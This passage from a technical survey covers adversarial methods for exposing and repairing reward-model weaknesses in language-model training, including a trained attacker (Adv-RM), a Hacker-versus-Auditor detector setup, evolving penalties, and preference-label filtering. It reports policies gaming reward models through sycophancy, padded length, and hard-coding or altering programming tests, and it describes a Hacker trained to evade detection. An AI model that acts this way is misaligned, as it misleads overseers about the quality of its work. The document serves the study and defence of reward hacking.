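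Pathmanathan and Huang make a similar point about their own method. They argue that a reward model that has learned to accept misspelled good responses doesn't lead policies to misspell words, because a policy stays close to its starting point and won't produce such text unless it already did. By the same reasoning, a reward model that gives low scores to misspelled refusals does little harm in policy training. They suggest that accepting such text is more useful when a reward model ranks material from other sources, which may contain typos or deliberate changes.

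With both searches, the developer also has to work out why a response fooled the reward model. A rewrite with a planted flaw is labeled with that flaw, but if a response has 49 edits, any of them could be responsible for its score. Pathmanathan and Huang say that their method finds failures but not the reasons for them, which would need a separate analysis. Neither search updates the model that proposes the text, so finding a weakness on one prompt doesn't help with the next.

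## Training a policy to attack the reward model

A search that edits one response at a time has to start again on every prompt. Adv-RM, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, instead trains a language model, the attacker, to write the attacks. If a trick works against the target reward model on one prompt, training makes the attacker more likely to use it on other prompts. Training takes many reward-model scores, but in the main test the trained attacker wrote only four responses per prompt.

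### How the attacker earns its reward

The attacker's reward has to rise with the target reward model's score and fall when the response is good. Training on the target's score alone would be ordinary policy training, which produces good responses as well as bad ones. Adv-RM uses a second reward model's score in place of a human judgment of whether the response is good.

Write R₁ for the target's score and R₂ for the second model's. Both are standardised, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold T(x) is the average score that the target gives to ordinary responses to the prompt x. If a response scores above the threshold, the attacker's reward is

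$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

If the attacker fails the threshold, it gets the target's score minus a large penalty, which should make failing worse than passing. The weight λ makes the second model's score count much more than the target's. Bukharin and colleagues tried λ values of 8, 10 and 12.

The table applies this reward to four invented responses to a prompt with a threshold of 0. The last two columns show what happens without the unequal weights or the threshold.

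| Response | R₁ | R₂ | Reward with λ = 10 | Equal weights (λ = 1) | λ = 10, no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer with random text in the middle | 1.2 | -2.0 | 21.2 | 3.2 | 21.2 |
| A good answer | 1.0 | 0.9 | -8.0 | 0.1 | -8.0 |
| An excellent answer | 4.5 | 1.0 | -5.5 | 3.5 | -5.5 |
| Obvious nonsense | -3.0 | -3.0 | Large penalty | Large penalty | 27.0 |

With equal weights, the attacker gets a higher reward for the excellent answer than for the one with random text. Both reward models score the excellent answer highly and differ only in how highly. Bukharin and colleagues anticipated this problem when they considered rewarding disagreement alone. With λ = 10, a good score from the second model reduces the attacker's reward so much that the attacker no longer gains by writing the excellent answer.

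Without the threshold, the attacker only has to write something that the second model scores as low as possible. Obvious nonsense then gets the highest reward, even though both models correctly give it a low score.

Their experimental results are consistent with this arithmetic. The full method met the strict criterion, a high target score with a very low gold score, on 93% of training prompts. This rate was 73% without a filter that discards failed attacks, 16% without unequal weights, and 0% without the threshold.

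The attacker starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. At each training step it writes four responses to a prompt, and the algorithm compares each response's reward with the average of the other three. If the four responses were those in the table, training would make the one with random text more probable. The reward has no term that keeps the attacker close to its starting point, so the attacker can drift towards text that a policy in normal training would rarely write.

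### Attack success on three reward models

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. The table shows how often each judge agreed that the attacked model had preferred the worse response. The last two columns give the human verdicts on two simpler attacks.

| Target reward model | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | Synonym swaps (people) | Over-optimised policy (people) |
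|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% | 20% |
| Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | 13% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% | 18% |

The human figures come from about 50 pairs each, so the margin of error for the two Nemotron models is about 10 or 11 percentage points. Chance could easily explain the gap between 83% and 79%, but probably not the gap between Adv-RM and the simpler attacks.

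The Llama judge's 24% on the 70-billion-parameter model stands out because the same judge was close to the human figure on the other two models. The judges also disagreed about synonym swaps, a much milder attack. Against the Skywork model, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 56% of the swaps, people 20% and Llama 2%. A developer who reports an attack success rate therefore has to say who or what judged the attacks.

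Adv-RM's attacker, with 8 billion parameters, fooled a reward model with 340 billion. The checking agent in the 2016 proposal had to be the more powerful one, but Adv-RM's attacker can be smaller because it trains against a fixed reward model and doesn't need to judge responses better than that model does.

The attackers found different weaknesses in each target, and the attacks transferred weakly or not at all. This may make the reward models look more different than they are. The attacks on the other two targets both used the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model as the second reward model, and the attackers were rewarded for responses that it scored very low. Any trick that also fooled the 70-billion model would have lowered their reward, so the lack of transfer to that model is mostly a result of the method. The results for transfer from the 70-billion model to the other two are more informative,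 because the attack on it used an unreleased Nvidia reward model as the second model.

### Turning attacks into training pairs

To repair the target reward model, Bukharin and colleagues pair each attack with an ordinary response to the same prompt, labelling the attack as rejected and the ordinary response as chosen. They pick an ordinary response that the target scores below the attack but above average, so that the chosen response isn't a poor answer.

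Suppose ordinary responses to a prompt average 0 and the attack scores 1.2. An ordinary response that scores 0.6 gives a usable pair. One that scores 1.5 doesn't, because the target already scores it above the attack. One that scores -0.8 would also give a pair that fools the target, but the response might be a bad answer.

No person checks these labels, which rest on the second model's very low score and the observation that responses this unusual are likely to be bad. When people judged pairs from the 340-billion-parameter model, they didn't confirm the attack in 21% of them, which suggests how often the labels may be wrong. Some of those pairs were probably ties, but a label that names a winner is also wrong when the responses are equally good.

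Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original human-labelled ones, train a new reward model from scratch, and then train a new attacker against it. A second round is useful because one attacker tends to find one kind of weakness and repeat it, so the first batch isn't very diverse. If training on that batch teaches the reward model to reject random text, for example, the next attacker has to find a different weakness. The first-round pairs stay in the training data, which should stop the old weakness from returning.

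The attack stopped working after two rounds, so the process ended there. Policies could also train for longer against the repaired reward models before the policies' quality declined. But a failed attack doesn't prove that a reward model has no errors left. Reinforcement learning improves an attacker by making its successful responses more probable, so the attacker has little to learn from when successes are too rare to appear in its samples. An attack that used a different starting model or a different second reward model might still find errors.

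The procedure costs three times as much as standard training. Bukharin and colleagues count 224 hours on A100 graphics processors for a standard run and 672 hours for a run with two rounds of Adv-RM. Training a reward model takes 4 hours on 8 processors, or 32 processor-hours, and training a policy or an attacker takes 12 hours on 16 processors, or 192. A standard run needs one of each:

$$32 + 192 = 224$$

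Two rounds of Adv-RM need three reward models (the original and two repaired ones), two attackers and the final policy:

$$3 \times 32 + 2 \times 192 + 192 = 672$$

This total includes only one reward model per round. A developer who also trains the second reward model would need another 32 hours each round. But the attackers account for most of the extra hours, so a developer who only wants to test an existing reward model would need 192 hours for a single attack.

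### Errors that both reward models share

Adv-RM misses errors that both reward models share, and its reward trains the attacker to avoid them. Suppose both models overrate the Sydney answer, with scores of 1.5 and 1.3. With λ = 10, the attacker's reward is 1.5 - 10 × 1.3 = -11.5, so training makes the answer less likely. Even if the second model scored it as average, the reward would be only 1.5, compared with 21.2 for the answer with random text. Training therefore favours flaws that the second model penalises heavily.

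Models trained on the same preference data are especially likely to share annotators' biases. In the simulated experiments, the two models were trained on the same data and differed only in its random order. Comparing them was enough to find unusual text that only one of them overrated, but it's a poor way to look for a bias in the data. A second model trained on other annotators' choices, and ideally from another base model, would catch more biases.

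A developer can avoid the second model by restricting the attacker to text that is certainly bad. Zhang and colleagues found their gibberish responses this way, by training an attacker with only the target's score as its reward. Responses from two versions of the attack outscored GPT-5's reference answers in 97.6% and 100% of cases. The labels are almost certainly correct, but the method can't find biased or subtly wrong answers, because those have to be readable.

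### Training a detector against the attacker

Bukharin and colleagues use attacks to retrain the reward model. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a detector to recognise responses that exploit it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues argue that disagreement between reward models fails to reveal exploitation when the models share biases from their training data, so they look for signs of it inside a single reward model.

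They train two models against each other:

- **The Hacker** is a language model that tries to get high scores from the reward model without being detected.
- **The Auditor** is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal representation of a response, just before the model turns it into a score. It outputs the probability A that the response is genuinely good.

The Hacker's reward is the reward model's score plus 0.5 times the natural logarithm of A, minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Take two invented responses. One scores 0.95, but the Auditor gives it only a 5% chance of being genuine. The other scores 0.80 and has a 90% chance. Leaving out the drift penalty, the rewards are

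$$0.95 + 0.5 \ln 0.05 = -0.55 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.80 + 0.5 \ln 0.9 = 0.75$$

The Hacker therefore learns to give up some of its score to avoid detection. The Auditor trains on the Hacker's latest responses as examples of exploitation, along with up to 1,000 earlier ones that scored high and escaped detection. Its examples of good responses are the chosen ones in the human preference data. After a warm-up period, the Auditor trains only when the Hacker has recently been evading it, so that the Auditor doesn't get too far ahead.

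Once both are trained, the Hacker is no longer needed, and an ordinary policy trains on the reward model's score multiplied by A², or by A³ for programming. In the example, the suspicious response now receives a reward of 0.002 and the other receives 0.65. Multiplication works only if scores are positive, because multiplying a score of -4 by a small number would raise the reward for a bad response. Beigi and colleagues report scores between 0 and 1 for their detection test, which would avoid this problem.

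They tested the method on three known kinds of gaming. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees. In the programming task, the policy could see some of the tests and cheat by hard-coding their expected outputs or changing the tests. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With the Auditor |
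|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 36.2% | 72.4% | 38.4% |
| Helpfulness | 41.3 | 76.8 | 77.2 |
| Average length in tokens | 148 | 347 | 162 |
| Overlap with reference text (ROUGE-L) | 21.4 | 23.1 | 24.1 |
| Programs that cheat | 4.2% | 61.3% | 19.6% |
| Programs that pass hidden tests | 28.5% | 34.2% | 35.8% |

The best results from five other defences were 47.2% for sycophancy, 195 tokens for length and 39.8% for cheating. With the Auditor, the policy kept the gains in usefulness and lost most of the gaming, except that cheating was still almost five times as common as before reinforcement learning. A revised version of the work also compares the Auditor with Adv-RM and with a reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses, and reports much less gaming with the Auditor than with the strongest alternative.

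In the Auditor's training data, every example labelled good is a chosen response from a preference dataset, and every example labelled bad comes from the Hacker. The Auditor could therefore do well by recognising what chosen responses look like, without learning anything about exploitation. Beigi and colleagues tested for this by reversing the cue that shows the direction of preference, which would mislead a detector that relied on it.

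They measured the results with AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random genuine response above a random exploit. Guessing gives 0.5. A simpler probe's AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.43, worse than guessing, so it must have relied heavily on the cue. The full method's AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.79.

Both sets of examples use prompts from the same distribution, so the Auditor can't infer the label from the topic. But different writers produced the responses, so it could still use a source cue, such as traces of the Hacker's writing style. Some of the Hacker's responses may also not be exploits. In one analysis the yield of verified exploits was 0.71. If that is a share of the Hacker's responses, more than a quarter of them had a doubtful label.

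The Auditor distinguished exploits from good responses much better than the reward model did. In a test with 500 good responses and 500 known exploits, all with high reward model scores, the reward model averaged 0.91 on the good responses and 0.89 on the exploits, while the Auditor averaged 0.82 and 0.19. The gap between the two groups was 0.63 for the Auditor and 0.44 for GPT-4, which was given only the text.

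The Auditor did less well on kinds of gaming missing from its training. An Auditor trained on sycophancy reached an AUC of 0.77 on length, but only 0.58 on cheating in programs. The Hacker's gaming also spread to other tasks. After training only on the programming task, it gave in to disagreeing users 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2%, although nothing had rewarded it for doing so. A developer who trains an Auditor on one task therefore can't assume it will catch the same policy's gaming on another.

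The published training time is about 72 hours on eight A40 processors, or 576 processor-hours. A40s are slower than the A100s used for Adv-RM, so the totals aren't directly comparable. The Auditor also has to run on every response during policy training, whereas a retrained reward model takes no more compute to run than the old one.

### Adding penalties while the policy trains

A separate attacker may find errors that the real policy would never exploit. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection in *ARES*, that Adv-RM repairs the reward model in isolation and does not address failures the reward model shares with the policy. Watching the policy itself is one way around this, since a policy trained on a flawed score ends up attacking that score anyway.

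Dynalize, the method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, uses two language models. Every five training steps, the first model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses, each labelled as scoring above or below the average for its prompt. It looks for flaws in the higher-scoring responses and describes at most one new flaw in a sentence or two. It needs evidence from at least two prompts, and a further check rejects any flaw that the list of earlier flaws already covers.

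The second language model, a smaller and faster judge, checks every response against the current list. Each flaw it finds costs the policy half a point:

$$\text{reward} = \text{reward model's score} - 0.5 \times \text{number of flaws}$$

If a response scores 1.4 but has three flaws on the list, its reward is -0.1. A plainer response with none of the flaws keeps its score of 0.8, so the policy learns to prefer it. A penalty is removed from the list once the sampled responses no longer trigger it.

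The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write counselling replies and short stories, for 200 steps each. They measured quality on two outside benchmarks. MindEval rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench rates creative writing from 0 to 100. "End" is the average over the last quarter of training.

| Measure | Reward model only, peak | Reward model only, end | With penalties, peak | With penalties, end |
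|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindEval | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| EQ-Bench | 58.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while quality fell. Penalties improved the final MindEval score by 0.45 points, but a developer who knew when to stop could have gained 0.30 of that by keeping the best checkpoint from training without penalties. Comparing the best checkpoint from each run is fairer, and by that measure the penalties added 0.23 points on MindEval and 3.2 on EQ-Bench.

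GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, simulated the patients and judged the conversations, so the results could have favoured its own idea of good counselling. Two other judges rated the same conversations and found final improvements of 0.46 and 0.64 points, so a biased judge probably doesn't explain the counselling result. The researchers report no such check for the stories.

About half of the final improvement on MindEval came from one of its five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and not formulaic. This fits the 20 counselling penalties, which covered flaws such as asking several questions at once, restating at length what the patient had just said, and opening with filler. Without penalties, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In creative writing, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

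Starting one reply with "Okay" is harmless, and a preference pair might give no reason to penalize it, but it becomes a flaw when most replies do it. A language model that reads 32 responses together can detect this repetition, while a reward model that scores one reply at a time can't. The researchers also tried training on longer conversations, where the reward model was given the policy's earlier replies, but the policy still exploited the reward model.

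Dynalize's main weakness is that it penalises a flaw only after the flaw has spread. The "Okay" habit grew just as it did without Dynalize until a suitable penalty was added to the list. Adv-RM is meant to find errors before policy training begins. Its pairs also change the reward model itself, so later policies can benefit from the correction without a judge. Dynalize's judge had to check about 100,000 responses in a single run, at 512 responses per step.

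The researchers also tested whether they could turn the penalties into preference pairs. From the counselling run, they chose responses that scored in the top quarter and had no listed flaws, and paired each with a flawed response to the same prompt. This gave about 15,000 pairs, which they added to the reward model's original set of roughly 30,000 before retraining it.

A new policy also exploited the retrained reward model. Its MindEval score rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising, and the flaws were mostly different from those found the first time. Accuracy on held-out pairs had not revealed the problem, as it was 78.5% before retraining and 78.6% after. Adding penalties during training still helped with the new reward model.

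The researchers conclude that correcting specific biases will leave a policy with others to exploit. Their result shows that one round of repair was not enough, but it's a weak test of adversarial pairs. They chose responses that the old reward model scored highly, but didn't require the flawed response in each pair to score higher than the other. The old model probably ordered many of the 15,000 pairs correctly, so those pairs would have taught it little. Adv-RM keeps only pairs that fool the target model, then attacks the repaired model in a second round because new weaknesses appear after the first.

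## Filtering out invalid and uninformative pairs

Every method for making adversarial pairs also produces some that are invalid or uninformative. An edit meant to add a flaw can leave the response as good as before, a search can turn a wrong answer into a right one, and an attacker can repeat the same trick many times. Before training on a batch, a developer needs to check that each pair is labeled correctly, exposes an error in the target reward model, and adds something the other pairs don't.

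The answers to these questions can differ for the same pair. Suppose the target reward model overrates length and the prompt asks for Australia's capital. If "Canberra" is chosen and "Sydney" is rejected, the label is correct, but the target probably ranks the pair correctly already. If the rejected answer is a long one in which a word swap has changed "Sydney" to "Canberra", the target still scores it above the bare "Canberra", but the label may now be wrong. The five-hundredth pair whose rejected answer is long and names the wrong capital can be correctly labeled and misranked by the target, yet add little to training beyond the first few hundred.

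| Filter | Evidence that the label is right | Evidence of an error in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM's thresholds | A very low score from a second reward model | An above-average score from the target |
| REFORM's reversal test | The policy that wrote the response | The target's reversed order |
| HARVE's fooled-pair selection | Construction, then review by law students | The target's reversed order |
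| Judging in both orders | A language model's consistent verdict | None |
| Human review | A person's verdict | None |

None of these filters compares a pair with the rest of the batch, so a developer has to check for repetition separately.

### What wrong labels do to the scores

Suppose that people prefer the better response in a certain kind of pair 95% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the correct margin is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Now flip 20% of the labels at random. The better response ends up as the chosen one either because people preferred it and the label survived, or because they preferred the other one and the label flipped:

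$$0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.77$$

A reward model that fits these labels perfectly learns a margin of ln(0.77/0.23) = 1.21, less than half the correct one. Collecting more pairs with the same noise doesn't help, because the share stays at 77%.

The two responses are still ranked correctly, but the smaller margin weakens policy training. Under the idealised formula for reinforcement learning with τ = 0.5, a margin of 2.94 multiplies the odds of the better response by 361, while a margin of 1.21 multiplies them by 11.

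Noise also shrinks large margins more than small ones. With 20% of labels flipped, no fitted margin can exceed ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, however obvious the difference in quality. If people prefer the better response 99% of the time, the margin falls from 4.60 to 1.35, barely above the 1.21 for a 95% preference. The reward model then barely separates terrible responses from bad ones.

Randomly flipping labels reverses the learned preference only if more than half of the labels are flipped. But mistakes in synthetic pairs tend to cluster, because one faulty rule produces many similar pairs. Suppose a rule for deleting hedges produces 3% of the training pairs, and 60% of those have the wrong label. Only 1.8% of the whole dataset is mislabeled, but most of the hedge pairs are, so their fitted margin is negative and the reward model learns to prefer the worse response. A developer therefore needs an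 error rate for each method and each flaw, since an average over the dataset would hide this problem.

### Noise in existing preference data

Human-labelled pairs contain errors too. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimated how many by running Cleanlab, a program that flags examples with doubtful-looking labels, on five public datasets. Each sample was a single labelled response rather than a pair.

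| Dataset | Annotators | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

A flagged label is statistically suspect but not necessarily wrong. If 60% of people prefer one response, 40% of honest labels will favour the other, and a program designed for one right answer may count them as noise. The reward model that Pathmanathan and Huang trained on HH agreed with 63% of held-out labels, which could reflect mistaken labels or honest disagreement. A perfect judge would agree with about 61% of labels if 39% were mistakes, and with about 60% if people were split 60 to 40 on every pair.

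The same paper proposes a filter called SelectiveRM. It matches labelled responses to the reward model's predictions, favouring matches where the two texts are similar and the prediction is close to the label. The filter only has to match a fixed fraction of the data, so it leaves out the worst matches, where a label contradicts the predictions for similar responses. The researchers tested it by flipping labels in the training data and keeping the test data clean. With the filter, the reward model explained 77% of the variation in test labels on PKU-SafeRLHF, up from 64%, and 31% on HelpSteer, up from 9%. The best fraction to keep was roughly one minus the noise rate, so a developer has to estimate that rate first.

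A filter like this could remove the most useful adversarial pairs. If a reward model has learned to prefer long answers, a correct label that rejects a long answer contradicts its predictions, just as a mistaken label does. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, discarding all 140 disagreements would remove 95 wrong labels and all 45 correctly labelled pairs that fool the target. The *Optimal Transport* paper acknowledges a related limit of its method, which assumes that clean labels agree better with similar examples than noisy labels do. Disagreement is a good reason to review a pair, but it can't show whether the label or the reward model is wrong.

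### Selecting pairs that fool the target

Adv-RM keeps an attack only if the target scores it above the average ordinary response to the same prompt and the two reward models disagree about it by more than 1.96 standard deviations above what is normal for ordinary responses. Bukharin and colleagues measure disagreement with the same weighted difference they use to reward the attacker.

With λ = 10, the second test is mostly about the second model. Suppose the two models' scores for ordinary responses have a correlation of 0.8. The standard deviation of the disagreement is then

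$$\sqrt{1 + 10^2 - 2 \times 10 \times 0.8} \approx 9.2$$

so the disagreement has to exceed 1.96 × 9.2 ≈ 18. An attack that the target scores at 1 passes only if the second model scores it below about -1.7.

In the simulated setting, 92.91% of the attacks on training prompts met the strict criterion with this filter, compared with 73.27% without it. The standard errors are 2.3 and 3.9 points, so chance doesn't explain the difference. If both figures describe the same pool of attacks, the filter discarded at least 21% of them. Of the attacks that passed the filter, 7% failed the strict criterion, but they weren't necessarily mislabelled, since 99.31% of those that passed the filter met the standard criterion.

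That is a favourable test of the labels, because the second reward model was trained on the gold model's judgments. With real reward models, people failed to confirm about a fifth of the attacks on the two Nemotron models.

REFORM filters training pairs before it generates anything, making variants only for the 5% with the lowest loss. Pathmanathan and Huang cite earlier work in which low-loss examples strongly influenced what a reward model learned. The target orders these pairs correctly by the widest margins, so only a large error can reverse the order. At a margin of 4, where the loss is 0.018, a variant of the preferred response has to score more than 4 points below the original. The two original responses also tend to differ clearly, which makes it easier to tell which class a variant belongs to. However, the loss comes from the target itself, so the 5% can also include mislabeled pairs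 that the target has learned confidently.

After generating the variants, REFORM keeps those for which the target reward model's ranking contradicts the preference label. It does not check whether the label still holds for each variant. Pathmanathan and Huang did not have people check the variants because of the cost, but they suggest that a developer could add a round of human annotation.

It is also unclear how many variants the reversal test removed. The HH training set grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, and the BeaverTails set from 73,907 to 81,297. Both grew by 10%, rounded down, as they would if each of the selected 5% of pairs had two variants and every variant passed. The researchers may have kept generating variants until enough passed, or the published sizes may not account for the filtering.

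HARVE, the repair method from the RewardHackBench study, uses only fooled pairs to estimate how each flaw changes a reward model's internal representation of a response. Liu, Bo and colleagues measured the cosine similarity (from -1 to 1) between the average change and the weights that produce the score. It averaged -0.05 with all training pairs and +0.24 with only fooled pairs, and they conclude that fooled pairs better isolate what the reward model wrongly rewards.

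The positive sign is weak evidence for that, because selecting only fooled pairs guarantees it. The score is a weighted sum of the representation's components, and in every fooled pair the change from the good response to the flawed one raises the score. The average of these changes must therefore have a positive cosine with the weights, even if the changes are otherwise random. A better test would be to edit one copy of the model using all pairs and another using only fooled pairs, then compare the two copies on new pairs.

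Still, the selection makes sense for this method. For the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model, the cosine with all pairs was -0.28, so the flaws lowered the score on average. Removing that direction would have weakened a mostly correct preference.

### Judging in both orders

A language model acting as a judge may favour whichever response it reads first. Bukharin and colleagues therefore counted a judge's preference only if the judge chose the same response in both orders. Randomising the order once per pair takes less compute, but it only turns the position bias into random label errors.

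The rule can also remove other mistakes. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its errors in the two orders are independent, it is right both times on 64% of pairs and wrong both times on 4%. The rule discards the other 32%, and 94% of the remaining verdicts are correct. But the errors are unlikely to be independent on adversarial pairs, since a response that fools the judge in one position will often fool it in the other. The Llama judge missed most of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model even though it judged every pair in both orders.

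### Curating 40 million pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combined human and machine filtering on a much larger scale in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources, kept 26 million, and used them to train reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Most of the pairs were not made to fool a particular reward model, but they can also be mislabeled or uninformative.

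The first stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. In each round:

1. People label a small "gold" set, and language models label a larger "silver" set.
2. A reward model trains on the silver pairs, and the gold pairs reveal its mistakes.
3. A program retrieves unverified pairs that resemble those mistakes.
4. Language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

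The program retrieves more pairs where the reward model is weaker. If the reward model gives the human label a probability p of 0.5 or less, the program retrieves eight similar pairs. Otherwise it retrieves 8(1 - p), rounded up, which is four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.9. The language models then vote, first over several answers from each model and then across models.

The second stage covers the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human labelling. If the best reward model from the first stage agrees with a pair's existing label, even barely, the pair stays in without another check. Otherwise, language models judge the pair instead. A further filter uses a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. It keeps a pair if this model and either the language models or the first-stage reward model agree with the original label. About 5 million pairs passed this filter.

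Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested whether curation mattered using an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage did not improve on the initial model, while adding curated pairs kept helping. A model trained on about 290,000 of the curated pairs outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

They also reversed the labels of discarded pairs and put them back into the training data. In the final version, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. The gain suggests that many of the discarded pairs had a clear winner and the wrong label, since reversing pairs that were mostly ties or correctly labelled should have added noise or done harm.

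Most of the benefit in the first round came from people. Filtering with language models alone improved the average score by only 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points for human filtering. What the annotators had to work with also made a big difference:

| What annotators used | Average score | Gain over the initial model |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good response needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
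| Also search engines, language models and a strict procedure | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same annotators labelled a different set of pairs in each condition, and reward models trained beforehand on those sets had differed by up to 0.6 points. The choice of pairs could therefore explain the 0.4-point gain but not the 3.2-point gain. Tools probably matter even more for adversarial pairs, because these often contain responses that look better than they are. An annotator who has to look up factual claims will reject the Sydney answer, while one who only reads both answers might not.

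### When a reward model selects its own pairs

The second stage is circular, because a reward model decides which labels need checking. This works well if the model's mistakes are independent of the labelling mistakes. If 10% of the same 1,000 pairs are mislabelled and the reward model misorders 5%, it agrees with 860 labels, of which 5 are wrong. Keeping only those 860 pairs cuts the error rate from 10% to 0.6%.

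Now suppose that the annotators and the reward model both overrate length, so all 50 pairs that the model misorders are among the 100 mislabelled ones. The model agrees with 950 labels, of which 50 (5.3%) are wrong. The language models review only the other 50 pairs. The wrong labels that remain reinforce the reward model's bias, which a policy could exploit in training.

Keeping only pairs where the filtering model agrees with the label also removes every pair that model misjudges. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* pipeline can keep some of these pairs because its language model judges can override the reward model, but this depends on the judges having different biases from the reward model. A judge from the same model family, or one trained on the same preferences, may make the same mistake.

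Adversarial filters are circular in the opposite way, because they keep only pairs where the model disagrees with the label. In the 1,000-pair example, about two thirds of those pairs had wrong labels. Filtering this way before checking the labels makes the batch much worse, even though every remaining pair appears to expose a model error. A test made only of pairs that fooled one model is also biased against that model.

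A developer can detect both problems by having people check random samples of the agreements and the disagreements. If 5.3% of the agreements were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain about 16 mistakes. If the reviewers found none, the developer could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%. Reviewing only the disagreements, where people usually look for mistakes, would miss the shared ones.

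### Pairs that repeat the same lesson

A thousand correctly labelled pairs can all expose the same error, especially if one trained attacker generated them. Some repetition is useful because the reward model has to learn that the flaw is bad on many kinds of prompt, which is why the Skywork pipeline retrieves several pairs similar to each mistake. Once there are enough pairs for that, adding more mostly increases the weight of one flaw in training.

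One way to measure repetition is to train on half of a batch and then score the other half. If most of the unused pairs no longer fool the reward model, training on them would change it little, because the slope of the loss falls from 0.73 at a margin of -1 to 0.05 at a margin of 3. Comparing the texts alone is less reliable because answers about different subjects can exploit the same weakness, and nearly identical answers can differ in the one word that matters.

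If an attacker wrote every rejected response, the reward model may learn to recognise the attacker's writing and correctly rank the pairs held out of training for that reason alone.

### Source cues

The toy reward model from the first section shows how this happens. It gives 0.5 points for being correct and 1.5 for being long, so it scores the Sydney answer 1 point above "Canberra". If the rejected responses in a training batch all come from one attacker with a recognisable style, the model can reach a margin of +2 in two ways. It can learn to give more points for correctness and fewer for length, or it can leave both unchanged and subtract 3 points for the attacker's style. Both solutions have the same loss on the batch, but with the second, the model still scores the Sydney answer 1 point above "Canberra" when an ordinary policy gives that answer in its own style.

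Edits can also leave such a cue. ByteDance's 2025 technical report on Seed1.5-VL, a model that handles images and text, describes reward models learning the pattern of the edits. Training on RewardHackBench's legal pairs carries this risk because GPT-5-mini rewrote only the flawed responses.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, show how much damage source cues might do. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They made safety pairs in several ways for the same 10,000 prompts, trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and tested each on 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5 for harm. The table gives the share of responses with the worst rating, averaged over the models.

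| Chosen response | Rejected response | Worst rating |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's preferred response | The model's own | 57% |
| From a larger open model | The model's own | 55% |
| From GPT-4o | The model's own | 54% |
| Human-labelled original | Human-labelled original | 26% |
| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the same pool | 22% |
| The model's own best | The model's own worst | 14% |

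A reward model picked the best and worst responses in the last two rows. GPT-4o's responses were presumably good examples of safe behaviour, yet training on them led to far more harmful output than training on the best responses from the model being trained. All the methods did about equally well on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

The training loss was a warning sign. It dropped almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o's responses were the chosen ones, but fell slowly when both responses came from the model itself. A simple linear classifier could also separate GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly. Safe and harmful responses should be easy to tell apart, so easy separation alone doesn't prove that there is a source cue. But if the model had learned the difference in safety, it would have become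 safer.

Wang, Chen and colleagues tried removing three likely source cues from the pairs that used the dataset's preferred responses. The share of worst ratings was 51% originally, 49% after matching average lengths, 60% after removing formatting marks and 53% after keeping only pairs with equally relevant responses. With 100 test prompts, the margin of error is about 10 points, so none of these is a clear change. The cue may be subtler, or it may be only part of the explanation. DPO has to make the chosen responses more probable relative to the rejected ones, which could be a problem if the policy would never generate anything like them. A reward model doesn't have this problem because it only scores responses. The results are therefore good evidence that mixing sources can go wrong, but only indirect evidence about reward models.

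### Removing source cues and testing for them

The 11-model pool still included GPT-4o and the larger models, but any model could supply either the chosen or the rejected response. The share of worst ratings was less than half of what it was when GPT-4o always supplied the chosen one, which suggests mixing sources as a remedy. For adversarial pairs, a developer can use some of the attacker's good responses as chosen ones and some flawed responses from other writers as rejected ones.

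When a language model plants a flaw in one copy of a response, it can also make a harmless change of similar size to the other copy, so that both contain traces of its style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used double rewriting to do this for individual features. The harmless edit needs its own check, because a language model can introduce a mistake when it rephrases a good answer.

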